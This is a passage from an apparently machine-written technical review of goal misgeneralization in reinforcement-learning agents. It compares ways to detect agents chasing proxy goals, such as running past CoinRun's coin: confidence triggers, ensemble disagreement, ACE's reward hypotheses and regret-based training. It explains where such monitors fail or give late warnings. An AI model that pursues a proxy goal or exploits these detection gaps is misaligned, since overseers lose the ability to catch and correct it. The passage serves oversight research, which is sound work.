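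Much of this conflict may not be real. The published version of the benchmark paper lowers the number of environments where confidence scores won from 10 to 1. A reversed rule for Deep SVDD, like the one in the first version's appendix, could have produced the larger number, but it is unclear whether it did. Deep SVDD did not necessarily win in the other 18 environments, since most of the differences could be too small to count.

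The two studies also differ in ways that could change the ranking.

| | Trinh and colleagues | Danesh and colleagues, first version |
|---|---|---|
| Change at test time | Coin moved | Harder levels or tasks, with no change of goal described |
| Likely cause of failure | Wrong goal | Lack of skill |
| Candidate thresholds for Deep SVDD | Percentiles of scores on training levels | Evenly spaced between lowest and highest score |
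| Cost of help | None; triggers compared at equal rates | A price for each step of help |
| Choice of threshold | Performance plotted across thresholds | One threshold, chosen in a rehearsal |

The most interesting explanation is that the studies tested different types of failure. Low confidence can mean that the agent lacks skill and the expert can help, but moving the coin creates no such difficulty for an agent that ignores it. Confidence scores could therefore be useful on harder levels and useless in Trinh and colleagues' test, without either study being wrong. Thresholds at the *p*th percentile gave request rates of about *p* per cent, which supports the claim about moving the coin.

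Differences in thresholds and scoring could explain the ranking equally well. Evenly spaced thresholds put Deep SVDD at a disadvantage in the benchmark. A penalty for asking for help also lowers the score of a detector that asks throughout the level, as Trinh and colleagues' feature-based detector did, unless the help is useful enough to offset the penalty. Because the count is so much lower in the published version, these technical explanations look more likely than a general advantage of confidence scores when difficulty changes.

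Running the same detectors with the same thresholds on harder levels and on levels with a misplaced coin would distinguish between the explanations. If asking for help based on confidence scores beat asking at random only on the harder levels, the type of failure would explain the difference. The package that provides the benchmark's Procgen games includes both kinds of level.

Random requests for help did surprisingly well in both studies, but the same researchers wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

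### Longer handovers, the maze and keys-and-chests

Trinh and colleagues list one-step help among the limits of their study. They propose that future work let the agent ask for longer periods of help, which would also reduce the overhead of switching control back and forth. Longer help could make some of the late requests useful. If the agent asked for help at the far wall and the expert kept control for 50 steps, the expert might have time to go back for a coin 20 steps away. With single steps, the weak agent soon undoes the expert's progress. Trinh and colleagues also suggest that the agent learn from the expert's actions, so that it would need less help over time.

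In YRC-Bench, the coordination rule decides at every step who acts, so it can leave the expert in control for many steps. Handovers may still be short, because a rule based on the weak agent's confidence will return control as soon as that confidence recovers, which could be one step away from the wall.

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the misplaced-coin experiment or published an ask-for-help test in the maze or keys-and-chests. Recent work on similar environments has instead studied which goals maze agents acquire (Brown and Young) and how to choose training levels that prevent goal misgeneralization (Abdel Sadek and colleagues).

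The maze would be a good second test, because the agent trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region might set off an entropy trigger at the decision square, in time to prevent a wrong turn. But if the expert took over for only one step, it would move the mouse one square towards the cheese, and the weak agent, confident again, might step straight back to the fork. They could repeat this until time ran out, with an ask-for-help rate of 50 per cent, and never reach the cheese. Leaving the expert in control until the mouse was near the cheese would avoid this, since the agent generally heads for cheese when close to it.

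The timing of a request for help would matter less in keys-and-chests than in CoinRun, where a late request often comes too late to earn any reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where the two goals lead to roughly the same behaviour, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where they usually differ. A weak agent could train on the first kind and an expert on the second. If an agent with seven surplus keys called for help after fetching five of them, the expert could still skip the last two and open the remaining chests, so the delay would lose only part of the discounted reward.

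To decide whether a request for help was timely, late or unnecessary, a researcher would first have to count the keys and chests the agent can reach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues count every key and chest in a level, reachable or not, and describe their classification as approximate. A level with ten keys might have only three within reach, so collecting all three could be correct play. The test would also need random requests at the same rate for comparison.

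## Signals from rival goals and from training-time regret

Confidence scores and most anomaly detectors use a single trained agent. If that agent has learned only to run right, its outputs may contain no trace of the alternative goal of going for the coin. Comparing several agents can reveal that goal if at least one of them has learned it.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A supervisor trains several agents that earn the same reward on the training levels, runs them all on each new frame, and flags the frames where their actions differ. Each agent can be completely certain of its own action. At the maze's decision square, for example, one might always step up and another always step left, and only comparing them would reveal the uncertainty about the goal.

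The timing of the alarm depends on what the supervisor compares. Suppose one hypothesis is that CoinRun rewards getting the coin, and the other is that it rewards reaching the right end.

| Comparison | When a difference first appears as the agent runs past the coin |
|---|---|
| The reward each hypothesis predicts for the current frame | At the end wall, where only one hypothesis predicts a reward |
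| The next action of a policy trained on each hypothesis | Where the two routes part |
| The loss under each hypothesis if the agent carries on | Once the coin is in view and the agent is going to miss it |

The first comparison is as late as the help requests that CoinRun agents make at the far wall. The second can cause false alarms, because two policies may part over something harmless, such as when to jump on flat ground. The third avoids both problems. For hypothesis i, let V_i*(s) be the best value achievable from state s, and let V_i^π(s) be the value if the agent continues with its own policy π. The alarm goes off when

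max_i [ V_i*(s) − V_i^π(s) ] > h

If a coin worth 10 is five steps away and the agent will run past it and never return, the loss is about 9.95 under the coin hypothesis and 0 under the other. If the supervisor judged only the next step, the loss would be about 0.02, because the agent could still turn back. The supervisor therefore needs to predict the agent's later actions, perhaps with an extra critic trained on each hypothesis. Nobody appears to have tested this rule on CoinRun.

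### Why an ordinary ensemble can share the wrong goal

Researchers usually get several candidates by repeating the same training with different random seeds. In CoinRun, this may produce many copies of the same proxy goal. The agents from Shah and colleagues' ten training runs earned almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. Even one agent that reliably collected visible coins would have raised the average with visible coins, so probably all ten shared the proxy and would have run past the coin.

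Suppose that 5 per cent of training runs produce an agent that pursues the coin. An ensemble of ten then has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such agent. But if the alarm goes off only when fewer than six members agree, one dissenter won't trigger it, and the chance of an even split is less than one in ten thousand. An alarm triggered by a single dissenter would catch more wrong goals, but it would also go off whenever one member made an ordinary mistake.

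In the colour-and-shape experiments, whether an ensemble disagrees depends on which feature preferences vary between seeds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that most of their agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so an ensemble of them would usually agree. With black backgrounds, they gave agents trained on a yellow line a choice between a red line and a green one. The agents divided roughly evenly between the two colours, though many had no strong preference. An ensemble of these agents would often disagree, because different agents had learned to rely on different colour channels.

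Some alternative goals are much rarer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one kept its skill and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, an ensemble of ten has about a 2 per cent chance of including one. A unanimous ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the shared goal is the intended one.

### Ensemble uncertainty on Procgen

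Ensemble disagreement has nevertheless been useful on unfamiliar Procgen levels. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained ten memoryless agents to earn reward and one agent with memory to visit as many different states as possible. At test time, each reward-seeking agent samples an action. If enough choose the same one, the combined system, called ExpGen, takes it. Otherwise the exploring agent takes over for a random number of steps. The random length keeps the system from shuttling between two squares, as a maze agent with one-step help might do at the decision square.

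Zisselman and colleagues trained on 200 easy levels of each game and tested on new ones. They compared ExpGen with a single PPO agent and with LEEP, an earlier ensemble method by Ghosh and colleagues. LEEP trains each member on a different subset of levels and penalizes disagreement between members. The maximum score in these three games is 10.

| Game | Single PPO agent | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO |
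|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.8 |
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The gains in Maze and Heist are large, but the gain in CoinRun is within the variation between runs. The test levels were new, but the coin and cheese kept their ordinary roles, so the scores don't show whether the ensemble would disagree about a misplaced coin. Giving each member different levels, as LEEP does, would not help if the coin were at the right end in every subset.

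ExpGen's agreement rule also mishandles duplicate buttons, because it compares sampled actions directly. If all ten members are certain to run right, but each picks among three equivalent buttons at random with equal probability, at least six will press the same button on only about 23 per cent of frames. A six-vote rule would report disagreement on the other 77 per cent, even though every member was running right. Grouping equivalent buttons before counting votes would fix this.

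What the agent does after the alarm also matters. Zisselman and colleagues' exploring maze agent learned to avoid the cheese because reaching it ends the episode and cuts exploration short. A similar agent in CoinRun would have the same reason to avoid the coin. The exploring agent could bring the ensemble into a new state, but some member of the ensemble would still have to pursue the coin.

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured disagreement between value estimates instead. Their agent has several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared feature extractor. Each head predicts a spread of possible returns for every action, in the form of N quantiles. Writing θ_ij for quantile j from head i, θ̄_j for its average over the M heads and Q for the average over all quantiles, they separate two kinds of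 uncertainty:

lack of knowledge = (1/NM) Σ_j Σ_i (θ_ij − θ̄_j)²

randomness in the outcome = (1/N) Σ_j (θ̄_j − Q)²

For example, an agent might have two heads with two quantiles each. If both heads predict returns of 0 and 10, they make the same uncertain prediction, so the first quantity is 0 and the second is 25. If one head predicts 10 and 10 while the other predicts 0 and 0, the heads disagree, so the first quantity is 25 and the second is 0. An alarm for rival goals should respond to this disagreement.

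Jiang and colleagues used the first quantity during training to steer the agent towards actions it knew little about, which worked considerably better than steering by total uncertainty. But more exploration could not have revealed the intended goal on the original CoinRun training levels, because the coin was always at the right end.

The shared feature extractor makes the alarm less reliable, because if the extractor discards information about a misplaced coin, none of the heads can respond to the coin. Fully separate networks don't depend on one extractor, though they may all discard the information independently. No known published work, including work from 2025 and 2026, measures ensemble disagreement on misplaced coins, misplaced cheese or surplus keys.

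### Training candidates to differ

Diversification methods try to produce rival candidates on purpose. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a two-stage method, DivDis, for training data that fits more than one rule. The first stage learns several rules, and the second uses a few labels from the new setting to choose among them. As Armstrong and colleagues describe it, DivDis trains one model with several heads and penalizes the mutual information between their predictions on unlabelled data. In simplified form, with two heads, it minimizes

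error of head 1 + error of head 2 + λ I(prediction 1; prediction 2)

The errors come from the labelled training data and the last term from the unlabelled data. If two heads each predict "reward" for half the unlabelled frames, their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one prediction determines the other. The penalty is zero when the predictions are independent, which for these heads means disagreeing on half the frames.

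Random-coin levels suit this method well. On training levels, touching the coin and reaching the end happen together, so a "coin" head and an "end" head can both fit the rewards. When the coin's position is random, the two events are much less closely related, and the two heads would have low mutual information.

The heads could also differ over something irrelevant, such as a background texture. Unlabelled levels in which mainly the coin has moved make the useful difference easier to find, but a designer who has such levels already has examples of the shift. If a method had to discover an unforeseen shift from the training levels alone, there would be many more possible rival goals to distinguish between.

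### ACE's two reward hypotheses

ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) applies diversification to the misplaced-coin problem. Armstrong and colleagues believed they were the first to use this approach in reinforcement learning.

1. The agent first learned on ordinary levels, where it could see which situations brought a reward. The input to ACE was the last two images, which show motion, with a grey bar at the top encoding the action.
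2. It then explored 50 random-coin levels, moving mainly right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. ACE compared these frames with the rewarded and unrewarded frames from training and produced two hypotheses. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right end and R₁ to getting the coin.
4. A person could look at one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis and choose the correct one. This choice provides a single bit of information.
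5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on random-coin levels, using its own estimate of R₁ as the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximized the average of R₀ and R₁. They tested each agent on 50,000 random-coin levels.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Difference from the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% | – |
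| Standard agent | 59.13% | +3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | +9.92 points |
| ACE after the human choice | 71.70% | +16.20 points |

The prudent score shows that keeping both goals can help even when nobody chooses between them, but the order in which the agent pursues them matters. If touching the coin ended the episode, as in ordinary CoinRun, an agent maximizing the average could earn more by reaching the right end first and then coming back for the coin. Its discounted reward would be about 0.96 if it reached the right end at step 35 and the coin at step 55, compared with 0.49 if it took the coin at step 15 and ended the level. While heading right, this agent would look just like one that had learned the wrong goal.

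### What the 3.63 points measure

The standard agent has a 3.63-point advantage over a script that switches at random among moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down, and that doesn't try to avoid monsters or lava. Armstrong and colleagues think the advantage may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at surviving and not getting stuck, which gives it more chances to touch a coin by accident. The figure is therefore not evidence that the agent was attracted to the coin.

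Langosco and colleagues used their invisible-coin baseline instead, so 3.63 points can't be compared directly with their results. Their baseline controls better for attraction because the agent's skill at avoiding hazards stays the same.

The choice of baseline also affects how large ACE's improvement appears. Armstrong and colleagues call it more than four-fold, the ratio of 16.20 to 3.63. If a more skilful script had scored 58 per cent, the same two agents would have given a twelve-fold improvement. ACE got the coin on 12.57 percentage points more levels than the standard agent and still missed it on 28.3 per cent. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels could shift each score by only about 0.4 points. Variation between training runs could be larger, and the paper gives only one score for each kind of agent.

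### What ACE needs before deployment

The agent received no rewards from the new levels, but it had other help that a deployed agent may lack. It could explore 50 of them in advance and train on more, and its failures there did no harm. The best-scoring version also needed a person who could recognize the intended goal in an image. Choosing between the two hypotheses could help only if one of them was the correct goal.

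Armstrong and colleagues used the hypotheses to retrain the agent and did not test them as an alarm. They don't report a false-alarm rate or how long before the coin the hypotheses would have led to different actions. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it found the two hypotheses. Two of the paper's five authors were at the company Aligned AI, and no independent replication is known.

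### Regret as a signal during training

A designer who can see the reward during training has a more direct way to find rival goals. The regret of policy π on level θ is the difference between the best possible return and the return the policy actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose a maze agent always goes to the corner and stays there. If the cheese is in the corner, its regret is 0. If the cheese is elsewhere, 20 steps away, the best possible return is about 0.98 and the agent gets 0, so its regret is about 0.98. If walls cut the cheese off, no agent can reach it and the regret is 0 again. High regret identifies levels that the agent fails but could learn to solve.

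Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to choose training levels. In effect, an adversary looks for levels with high regret while the agent learns to reduce it. One method, robust prioritized level replay, samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps up to 4,096 of those with the highest regret for training. If one level in a thousand is distinguishing and levels arrive in batches of 256, a distinguishing level turns up about once every four batches. Ordinary training would use it once, whereas the replay method can reuse it until the agent learns to go for the cheese. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the levels it keeps to produce more like them.

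Choosing levels with low returns instead of high regret does not work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this on the corner maze, about 80 per cent of the stored levels had unreachable cheese and about 18 per cent were ordinary corner levels, for most training mixtures. The agents performed poorly even with the cheese in the corner.

They also prove that, for fully visible levels, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible has a return within ε of the best on any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. Ordinary training has no such guarantee when distinguishing levels are rare.

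The guarantee weakens when the agent can't tell which level it is in, because even the best policy then has some regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) points out that an adversary may keep choosing levels whose regret can't fall any further. Learning then stalls, although the agent could still improve on other levels.

### The corner maze and keys-and-chests

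Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mixture from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison. They then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Training method | Corner maze | Keys-and-chests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the fixed mixture | Misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% | Misgeneralized until the share reached about 10% |
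| ACCEL, with the best return estimated from experience | Succeeded at 1% | Did worse than ordinary training |
| ACCEL, with the best return computed exactly | Succeeded at every share from 0.001% up | Succeeded at every share from 0.001% up |

In the corner maze, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent, but only some worked at lower shares. Ordinary training needed 10 per cent, well above the 2 per cent that sharply reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun, so the threshold depends on the environment.

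The failure in keys-and-chests came from ACCEL's estimate of the best possible return on a level, which was the highest return observed there so far. With ten keys and three chests, an agent rarely opens all three chests by chance. If it has never opened more than one, the estimated best is one chest and the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret could be two chests. The adversary therefore did not favour these levels. Computing the best possible return exactly meant checking 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests, which is feasible in a small game but would quickly become impractical in larger ones.

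Replay could not help when the training mixture contained no levels that distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization if its designers let the editor create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. The reward on those levels must also be correct, because a reward for reaching the corner would reinforce the wrong goal.

### Fewer failures without better warnings

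Designers can estimate regret during training because they see the reward and can estimate the best possible return. A supervisor in deployment may know neither. Rival goal hypotheses could provide a substitute, since each implies its own reward, but the resulting alarm would be no more reliable than the hypotheses.

Regret-based training can also make an agent fail less often without making its failures easier to detect. Suppose an agent goes to the wrong place on 600 of 1,000 levels, and better training reduces this to 50, making the agent much safer to deploy. If entropy has the same distribution on successes and failures, its AUC for detecting failures is 0.5 both before and after the improvement. A threshold that flags 1 per cent of levels would catch about 6 of the 600 failures, or perhaps one of the 50.

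Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results concern the first kind of improvement. They measured returns on the true and proxy goals, and how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, they mapped performance for 122 cheese positions with the walls unchanged, and found that some training methods left blind spots where the agent still did badly. Comparing action entropy inside and outside those blind spots would test whether it gives any warning of the remaining failures. The entropy values could not be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues' agents, because the entropy bonus in the new corner maze had a weight of 0.001, a tenth of the original.
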